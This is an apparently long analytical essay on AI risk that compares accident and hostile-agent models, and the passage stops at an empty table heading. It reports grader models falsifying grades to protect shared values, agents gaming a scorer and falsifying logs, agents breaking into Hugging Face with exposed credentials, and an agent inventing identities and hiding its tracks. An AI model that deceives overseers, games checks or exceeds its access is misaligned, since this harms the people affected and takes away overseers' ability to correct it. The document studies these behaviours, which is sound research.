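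The best evidence of goal-directed behaviour in the 2026 study comes from a simpler test. Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's behaviour, and may use the grades in training. Lynch and colleagues asked models to grade 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions concerned experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others concerned mass surveillance. The graders had to say whether Sonnet had complied, and the correct answer was always no.

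The researchers varied a sentence about what would happen next. In the standard version, future models would learn to avoid behaviour graded as non-compliant, so a truthful grade would discourage refusals like these. In the reversed version, a truthful grade would protect such refusals. A third version did not mention the consequences. Each percentage is based on 90 gradings:

| Grader | Truthful grade discourages refusal | Consequence not stated | Truthful grade protects refusal |
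|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% wrong | 27.8% wrong | 16.7% wrong |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% wrong | not given here | 3.3% wrong |

The models gave false grades much more often when a truthful grade would have an effect they opposed, and they sometimes wrote in their reasoning that this was why. Random error can't explain this pattern, because the transcripts and the correct answer were the same in every version. A simple misunderstanding of the question can't explain it either, because that should have caused about as many errors in each version.

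When Lynch and colleagues defined compliance more clearly, most of the false grades disappeared. Mythos Preview graded only 6.7% of the transcripts wrongly in the standard version and mostly declined to give a grade. But when they instead kept the original definition and added an official option to decline, some Claude models still gave false grades. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 26.7% of the time, and Opus 4.8 16.7%.

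Models from other companies gave far fewer false grades in the standard version, and the rates the study highlights range from 1.1% to 14.4%. This doesn't show that they are more honest, because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to care about, and other models might be dishonest for other causes.

The graders' goal was to preserve refusals to help with surveillance or cruelty, which many people would share and which was not obviously hostile to human interests. But Gallow found that agents tend to have reason to protect their current goals, and these graders acted to protect values they shared with the model they were grading. If a grader's values were bad, the same behaviour would hide the problem from the people trying to correct it. It could also affect many copies at once, since one Claude model may excuse another's actions to protect the values they share.

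### Occasional but deliberate

The formula for pass-or-fail results also works for harmful acts if each one counts as a failure. Blackmail in 96% of attempts gives an error incoherence of 4%, and Gemini's 11 covert acts of sabotage in 20 runs give 45%. In another scenario, where a company misreports a safety result, Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company in 3 of 20 runs, which gives 85%.

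Opus 4.7's leaks are mostly incoherent by this measure, which shows how much a model's failures vary between attempts. But an act that is rare across attempts can still be carefully planned within one, and sending documents to outsiders without permission is hardly a random slip. If one copy in 100 does something like this, a company that runs 1,000 copies should expect about ten cases.

Variation between attempts still offers some protection. To carry out a months-long plan to take power, an agent must keep the same goal from week to week, and its copies probably have to agree with one another. If 15% of copies would leak a secret, the other 85% might report them. The results of Hägele and colleagues are therefore better evidence against a long conspiracy than against a single harmful decision.

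### Models that recognise a test

All these experiments rely on models behaving roughly the same in tests as they do elsewhere. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, and OpenAI measured how often models mention in their written reasoning that they are being tested. During one training run, the share rose from 2% to 20.6%. These figures are probably too low, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

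A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might act out the story the researchers seem to want. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the possibility of a test in 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage scenario, more than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These rates are too close, and the samples too small, to show that suspecting a test made any difference. Lynch and colleagues still found it striking that the model that mentioned a test most often also hid its sabotage most often.

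There is clearer evidence that awareness of a test can hide bad behaviour. Anthropic has reported substantial progress against blackmail in its original scenarios, where Claude Opus 4 had a blackmail rate of 96% in 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 0%. When researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its rate rose to about 7%. Altering a model's internals can have other effects, so 7% may not be its natural rate either. The results suggest that much of the improvement was real, but that the perfect score depended at least partly on the model recognising the test.

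## Did the AI break-ins of 2026 look like accidents or like attacks?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each discovered that models under test had acted against real companies and people, whereas the people a model deceives or sabotages in laboratory scenarios are fictional.

Hugging Face, which noticed the break-in first, disclosed on 16 July an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" and said it had told the police, though it didn't know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own and had been taking a test. Both companies had good reason for their descriptions, an attack and a test that went wrong. But what the agents did, and what they expected to come of it, is better evidence of whether the break-in was more like an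 accident or an attack.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a practice target. To pass, an agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It relied on sealed computing environments, called sandboxes, to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

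In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI states that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Some are probably impossible, because the flaw the agent has to use gives no access to the flag. OpenAI had also trained the research model behind most of the agents to be highly persistent.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents behaved. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. The next evening one agent, stuck on an impossible task, found a place to leave messages for other agents and asked for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

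Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and they wrongly concluded that the scorer would also read a record of their work and fail them if they had not used the intended flaw. They spent the next few days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets ran experiments likely to ruin their own scores so that the others could learn about the scorer. Many looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though every falsification it found was a small trial.

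The agents targeted Hugging Face to look for data that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet. The next day the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to join in, bringing the total to about 700. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of the programs that process data for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. By then they had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

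### What the agents were after

METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
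| Helping other agents | 21 |

Around 60% of them seemed to be motivated mainly by learning about the scorer. These figures are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, made the classifications, and the investigators had no time to check them closely. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but could not rule them out, and found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

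The third row is the most relevant to the hostile-agent model. The agents' final goal was only to pass a test, yet two thirds of them also aimed to get access and credentials, often without a clear plan for using them. That looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, although agents taking a hacking test may just have learned that credentials tend to be useful.

The agents also knew they had no permission. In the transcripts METR checked for this, no agent concluded that breaking into Hugging Face was part of its task. Some wondered whether joining in was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another could have deleted some of Hugging Face's running servers and decided that this would be too unethical, but it kept using credentials it had no right to use.

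### How much of it was an accident?

OpenAI's explanation of the causes is closer to the accident model. The company blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that led other agents astray. It also found that training had unintentionally rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program by studying its outputs. Instead, it obtained the program itself, copied it and earned a reward. Attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model.

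"Rare and unexpected" is too generous, however, because there were warning signs for weeks. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. On 26 June they gained administrator access to the system that stored the notes. A security alarm alerted staff to the activity the next day, but they decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents overloaded the system with traffic and it went down. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Maas had worried that people might not recognise a near miss in an opaque AI system. OpenAI's staff saw several near misses, but its leaders still did not understand what the messages between agents meant.

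OpenAI then tried to repair the fault. On 5 and 6 July it took the compromised system offline, replaced it with a clean one and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day new agents had found another way to communicate. The comparison with machinery is weakest here, because ordinary machines don't search for new ways to do what a repair was meant to prevent. The agents were probably not reacting to the repair, which most of them had no reason to know about. They were searching for any way to pass, and blocking the known routes left others open.

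### Anthropic changes its explanation

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of those runs its models had broken into the systems of a total of three organisations. Each time, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open.

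The three models responded differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on, assuming that the company was part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It had noted early on that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that the internet it could see was a simulation.
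- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It stopped when it realised that its victim was real.

Anthropic concluded at the time that these cases were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It said the models had done the task they were given in the test while mistaken about where they were.

In a later and much longer assessment, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion. It had found a fourth case, from January 2026, that its first search had missed, and it had tested whether the models' stated beliefs explained their behaviour. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more willing to mention possible harm but attacked about as readily as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed fresh copies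 of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the evidence without the rest of the context, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", and it regrets having accepted the models' own accounts of what they believed. An ordinary misunderstanding should disappear when somebody corrects it, but this one mostly persisted. It also always supported continuing the task, much as the false grades in the 2026 laboratory study supported the outcome the graders preferred.

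The other two models behaved differently in the same test. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, so its error was at least partly an honest mistake about permission. The research model, which had seemed the best behaved, kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck.

### The fake reviewers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models through a simulated network attack between 25 and 28 July, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

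In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

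AISI had made this easier. It deliberately gave the agents internet access, and Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told them what they were not allowed to do there. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI says that deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task".

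The agent may not have known it was dealing with real people. AISI describes the evidence as mixed, and Anthropic's experience with the same model is a reason to be wary of what the agent wrote about this.

### Ten in 122 and 700 in 1,200

AISI's ten runs are 8% of the total, which could be the failure rate of an unreliable machine. At Hugging Face, 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board (58%) joined the attack. These percentages alone can't show that the AISI runs were scattered accidents or that the Hugging Face attack was a conspiracy.

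The 1,200 agents were only those that found the message board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the roughly 700 attackers were at most about 4% of the total. Even without communicating, about 700 of the 1,200 would have attacked if each had a 58% chance of doing so.

The timing rules out independent failures. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% of them were taking part when one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share rose to more than 90% within hours, although some agents may have helped only briefly.

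A shared cause explains part of this. About 95% of the attackers ran on the same model, with the same training and the same kind of task, so many were likely to fail in the same way once an opportunity appeared. But they learned of the opportunity from other agents' messages, and then split the work between them. They also weren't simply following orders, since only a quarter of the agents in METR's sample gave an assignment as a reason for joining. Most saw what the others were doing and decided to help.

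AISI's runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The misbehavior was also unevenly spread across models. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models did not misbehave in their 44 combined runs, which are too few to say much about any one model.

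Anthropic's figures show how much a failure rate depends on which runs are counted. Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,500. But when Anthropic simulated the situation Mythos 5 had been in, the model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Most of the 141,006 runs presumably never put a model in that situation. Similarly, by OpenAI's figures, an unsolved ExploitGym task was more than 40 times as likely as any other to come up on the message board.

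A low overall failure rate is little reassurance if a system fails often in particular conditions and those conditions become common, or if the system can bring them about itself. A high failure rate in those conditions doesn't prove that an agent caused the failures, since the dryer with the dangerous standby mode might also have failed often in the wrong conditions.

### Scoring the cases

| Case | Fits the accident model | Fits the hostile-agent model |
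|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Impossible tasks, mistakes in training, alarms that staff misread | Agents knew they had no permission, shared the work and found a new route after a repair |
| Mythos 5 and the malicious package | An open connection that nobody knew about | It went to great lengths and explained away evidence of harm |
| Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | The same kind of misconfiguration, and a confusing name | It carried on after recognising that the company was real |
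| Anthropic's research model | The same kind of misconfiguration; it stopped when it saw its mistake | It kept attacking in most reruns |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | Deliberate internet access, vague rules, some faulty prompts | It invented people, covered its tracks and cheated even when it had no need to |

Every case has entries in both columns because the accident column mostly covers how people let the situation arise, while the other column covers what the system did once it was in that situation. The Opus 4.7 case is the closest to a pure accident, since the model acted differently when it had better information, and the Hugging Face case is the furthest from one.

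None of the reports found that an AI wanted to harm people. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task, and AISI also traced the behaviour to the task it had set.

Hostility doesn't require malice, though, and the Hugging Face agents were hostile in a weak sense because they knowingly broke into a company's systems to improve their scores. The harm was to property and privacy, and at least one agent was unwilling to destroy anything. The most important question for the hostile-agent model is whether they would have done something worse for the same reward, and OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave that question out of the investigation.

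The incidents provide much less support for the idea of an AI that behaves well until it is ready to act. These agents misbehaved during tests and often wrote down what they were doing. Nearly all the deception OpenAI found was aimed at automated graders, and there was little sign of attempts to mislead human reviewers. AISI's agent did try to mislead people, but it did so to get its code accepted that week rather than to win trust for later.

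### Competing readings

The software writer Simon Willison saw the British case as an accident, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026). Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* emphasized deception instead. Both descriptions are fair, since AISI did not mean to attack anyone but its agent deliberately invented people.

OpenAI presents the break-in as both an accident and an attack in the same document. It refers to a "rare and unexpected confluence", which fits a company's explanation of why this should not happen again. It also calls the break-in the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", which fits a warning to others about what attackers will soon be able to do.

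Some evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that known control methods would have prevented the break-in. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. Anthropic says its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

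Both companies were evaluating their own work, and with hindsight. Anthropic also reports that its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which should worry anyone who relies on monitoring. In Anthropic's test, the monitor believed the model's argument that it was in a simulation, just as the model had.

Bengio's warnings are closer to the hostile-agent model, but he also counted the environment among the causes, so he doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. They emphasize the environment, which people can fix with methods they already have. Bengio adds that a misaligned goal and the capability to pursue it are now present too, so the environment has to contain the AI every time.

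The evidence counts against a publicity stunt to show off powerful products, which Pinsent Masons reports some commentators suspected. Hugging Face went public before it knew that OpenAI was involved, AISI sells no AI models, and Anthropic's second account makes its product look worse than its first account did.

### Incidents that nobody noticed

There are more cases than these. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and it wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the motives behind the worst.

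Any count of AI break-ins will be too low and probably uneven. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed. Anthropic searched for break-ins only because OpenAI had made its own case public, and its first search missed an incident that was already six months old. A database that collects AI incidents from press reports would have contained none of them. Companies that keep detailed records and search them will also appear to have more dangerous models than companies that don't.

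The bias matters for choosing between the two models. People notice a noisy failure, such as agents overloading a server, whatever caused it. But a system that hid its actions well would be missing from the record, so we can't tell from the known cases how common such systems are.

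## Do the two models cover what experts fear?

In each of the 2026 break-ins, an AI system did something its developers had not wanted. Some researchers worry more about AI that does what its owners ask. The dangers they describe can arise without a malfunction or a system turning against people, so neither the accident model nor the hostile-agent model quite fits.

### Pressure that makes disasters likely

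In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called one group of these dangers *structural*, a term Krueger later used for what he saw as most of the risk. They thought discussions of misuse and accidents look only at the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

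Their historical example is the First World War. European armies planned to mobilise by rail on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, this helped turn a series of largely defensive decisions into a continental war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

AI could put similar pressure on nuclear powers. Deterrence depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country track another's missiles and submarines, the second country might fear losing them and escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. A war that started this way might not involve any AI weapons. This shift in power resembles those in Goldstein's argument, except that both sides are human.

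Structural pressure can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. Better vision software would not have removed the pressure behind that decision. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

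It is hard to test how much a structural cause contributed to a disaster. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still debate the role of the railways, and that it remains to be seen how plausible the nuclear scenario is. Europe also got through several crises in the decade before 1914 without a general war, though its railways were much the same. Some pressure lies behind almost every decision, so an investigator can nearly always find a structural cause afterwards. The Uber case is more convincing than the war because it is fairly clear what would have changed the outcome.

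### Small harms that add up

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. On the *decisive* route, an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligent AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the *accumulative* route, lesser disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock causes irreversible collapse. She compares this to the buildup of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

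Her example is set in 2035. Fake videos are nearly impossible to detect, criminals break into networked household devices, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automated trading has made markets less stable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets collapse, riots spread, and people who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on what is happening. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

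Suppose that a severe shock has a 10% chance of occurring each year, and that society would fail to recover from one such shock in 1,000. The risk of permanent collapse is then 0.01% a year. If years of smaller harms raised the failure rate to one in ten, the risk would be a hundred times higher, at 1% a year, even though shocks had not become more common. An analyst who assessed each of the smaller harms separately would miss this increase.

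The final blow in Kasirzadeh's story is an attack by an unnamed attacker, which could be a criminal, a government or a hostile AI. Her accumulative route can therefore include either of the other two models. It also gives a reason why an event that is survivable in one decade might be fatal in another.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread fast, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little reason to think the damage would be permanent. Her scenario doesn't really explain why survivors could never rebuild, which her argument requires.

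### Gradual disempowerment

Life is visibly getting worse in Kasirzadeh's 2035 scenario, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which it might seem to be getting better for a long time.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought to function, which creates an incentive to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the systems will depend less on people, and people will also be less able to steer them.

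Labour has received around 60% of US national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of that output. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI took over most work and nothing replaced the wages, companies would earn more by serving other customers, including AI-run businesses. A firm that insisted on human decision-makers would tend to lose out to competitors that didn't.

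Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live on income from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also had automated police, it would no longer have to worry about officers refusing an order.

Ideologies that destroyed their followers have usually disappeared with them, which has been a crude safeguard. But AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even without human followers.

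Fixing one of these systems can weaken another. For example, the obvious remedy for lost wages is for the state to pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely for their economic security on the goodwill of a government that no longer depended on them.

In the milder result that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are comfortable but have little say over where society is going. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

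Gradual loss of control can happen without any AI seizing power, even if each system does exactly what its owner requests. A developer could align every individual model and still contribute to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. Much of the remedy it proposes concerns how society manages the spread of AI and meets people's basic needs.

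The end of the story comes close to the hostile-agent model. An AI that buys up farmland, knowing that people will go hungry, is willing to harm them to reach a goal, even if it breaks no law and its owner approves.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would let things get that far. He objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback loops that make the danger worse, he argues, but leave out those that would hold it back. People also act on what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and the prospect of very powerful AI could set off political movements and serious conflict before the technology arrives. He calls such an upheaval a *social singularity*.

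This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, while states became better at predicting and suppressing unrest. That answer is more convincing late in the process, after people have lost most of their bargaining power, than in the early years, when employers still need workers and politicians still need votes. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance in those early years, though not to expect it to succeed, and a violent backlash could itself do great damage.

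### Misuse belongs partly to each model

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* defines misuse risks as those that come from human decisions and actions, and classifies takeover by a misaligned AI as an accident. Misuse shares some features with the accident model and some with the hostile-agent model.

Suppose an AI service has 100 million users and one in a million of them, or 100 people, wants to cause mass harm. As in the accident model, almost every use is harmless, and the number of dangerous users rises in proportion to the total number of users. But those 100 people choose their targets. They look for the weakest safeguard, and when the developer strengthens it, they look for another.

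If a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful requests, a user who asks once has a 1% chance of getting through. If attempts are independent, someone who rewords the request 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then tell others what worked. The 1% failure rate, though accurate for a single request, is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined person will get through.

Random sampling would also be a poor way to study these users, because a sample of 1,000 has only about a 0.1% chance of including even one. Developers can do better by hiring people to attack the system. Such tests are more informative for a model that is merely too obliging than for one that may be concealing its aims, because there is no reason to expect the obliging model to behave better for hired attackers than for real ones. But the hired attackers may be less inventive or less patient.

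The mixture changes when the dangerous user is a government. Unlike one bad customer among millions, a government may own the model and be able to remove the safeguards. The number of users then matters much less than what that government wants.

### What a survey of experts can show

Surveys can show which of these dangers experts have in mind and how much they disagree, but not how often AI causes a catastrophe, because there is no record of catastrophes to check the answers against. The results also depend on who replies. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* points out that people who found the subject silly may have thrown earlier surveys away.

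For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, mostly from academic researchers. He asked how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, and found two clusters of beliefs. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI. People in the other cluster saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

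These clusters resemble the accident and hostile-agent models, but they are patterns of correlation, not two camps of respondents. For example, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both.

Field's figures also suggest that safety researchers and academics differ much more on whether people could stop an advanced AI than on what it would want. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave an average of 3.71 to the statement that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AIs, and academics gave 3.35. On whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, the averages were 1.29 and 2.93. This comparison is tentative because the sample included about ten safety researchers at most.

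Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, and causation could run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. Field also gave participants a short text to read, usually a warning about AI or technology in general, and their opinions hardly changed. This result doesn't support his explanation, though a few minutes of reading may be too little to change anyone's mind.

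One respondent rejected both models. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, they named the idea that the risk comes from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

### Five ways for things to go wrong

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, put such alternatives directly to researchers in AI safety and governance. They sent their survey to 135 people and received 75 responses. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and then divide the probability between five scenarios and "other":

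| Scenario | What happens | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Hostile-agent model |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and people lose all of theirs | Hostile-agent model |
| Easily measured goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence | Gradual disempowerment |
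| War | Developments in AI lead to or worsen a war between people | Structural risk |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | Mixed case |

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". But respondents disagreed strongly. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, while most respondents gave at least three of the options 10% or less. The median respondent put 50% on the first three scenarios together, leaving about half the probability for the rest, even in a field known for worrying about misaligned AI.

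None of the five is a plain accident, such as Arnold and Toner's missile defence system that mistakes glare for an attack. A respondent who most feared such an accident would have had to choose "other" or count it as "war". The survey therefore can't show how much weight these researchers gave to the accident model.

A reader also noticed that the definition of an AI catastrophe was so broad that it technically covered a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. Clarke and his co-authors had meant to include such cases, but agreed that respondents might not have realised this. They advised treating the results only as an indication of which scenarios people find plausible.

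### What would change people's minds

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks in spring 2023 trying to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, and were suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

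| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

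Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so the disagreement wasn't a simple misunderstanding. Both groups expected very capable AI, but they disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

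The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would shift their views. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without such a finding. Otherwise the groups wanted different evidence. The sceptics were most interested in lethal technologies and harmful power-seeking, and the concerned group in progress on alignment.

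Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. The sceptics gave these answers before the sabotage that Lynch and colleagues recorded and the break-in at Hugging Face. Both events are closer to the demonstrations the sceptics asked for than anything they could have seen in 2023.

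### A 2026 survey of 24 risks

Most expert surveys ask how likely a catastrophe is without asking how it would happen. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030. They used the *Delphi method*, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The three rounds took place in late 2025, before the incidents of the following summer.

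If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% from dangerous capabilities and 16.6% from competition between developers or states. Competition is a structural risk in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because a race can lead people to release unsafe systems. Inequality and unemployment, which are central to gradual disempowerment, were among five risks that stayed above 10% even assuming practical precautions.

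"Catastrophe" here is a much lower bar than extinction. It could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. According to Carlsmith, Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion.

The figures are also hard to combine because the risks aren't independent, since one disaster could count under several headings. The experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with precautions. If the risks were independent, that would imply at least a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe in that period. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies.

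Their categories separate some causes of harm better than others. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do damage. "Dangerous capabilities", which got the 21.5%, covers abilities such as deception and self-copying that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or an accident. Two experts could therefore give it the same high score while one pictured a hostile AI and the other an unnoticed fault.

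## What precautions does each model call for, and do they conflict?

Two experts who rate the danger equally may still disagree about what to do. If AI fails the way machinery does, developers should test it widely, release it gradually, report what goes wrong and pay for the damage, because each small failure helps them make the next version safer. If AI may turn out to be a hostile agent, people have to set limits earlier, while they can still decide what to build and what to connect it to. Developers may see no small failures to learn from if a system conceals its aims, and its first serious attack may be irreversible.

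| Precaution | If AI fails by accident | If AI conceals hostile goals |
|---|---|---|
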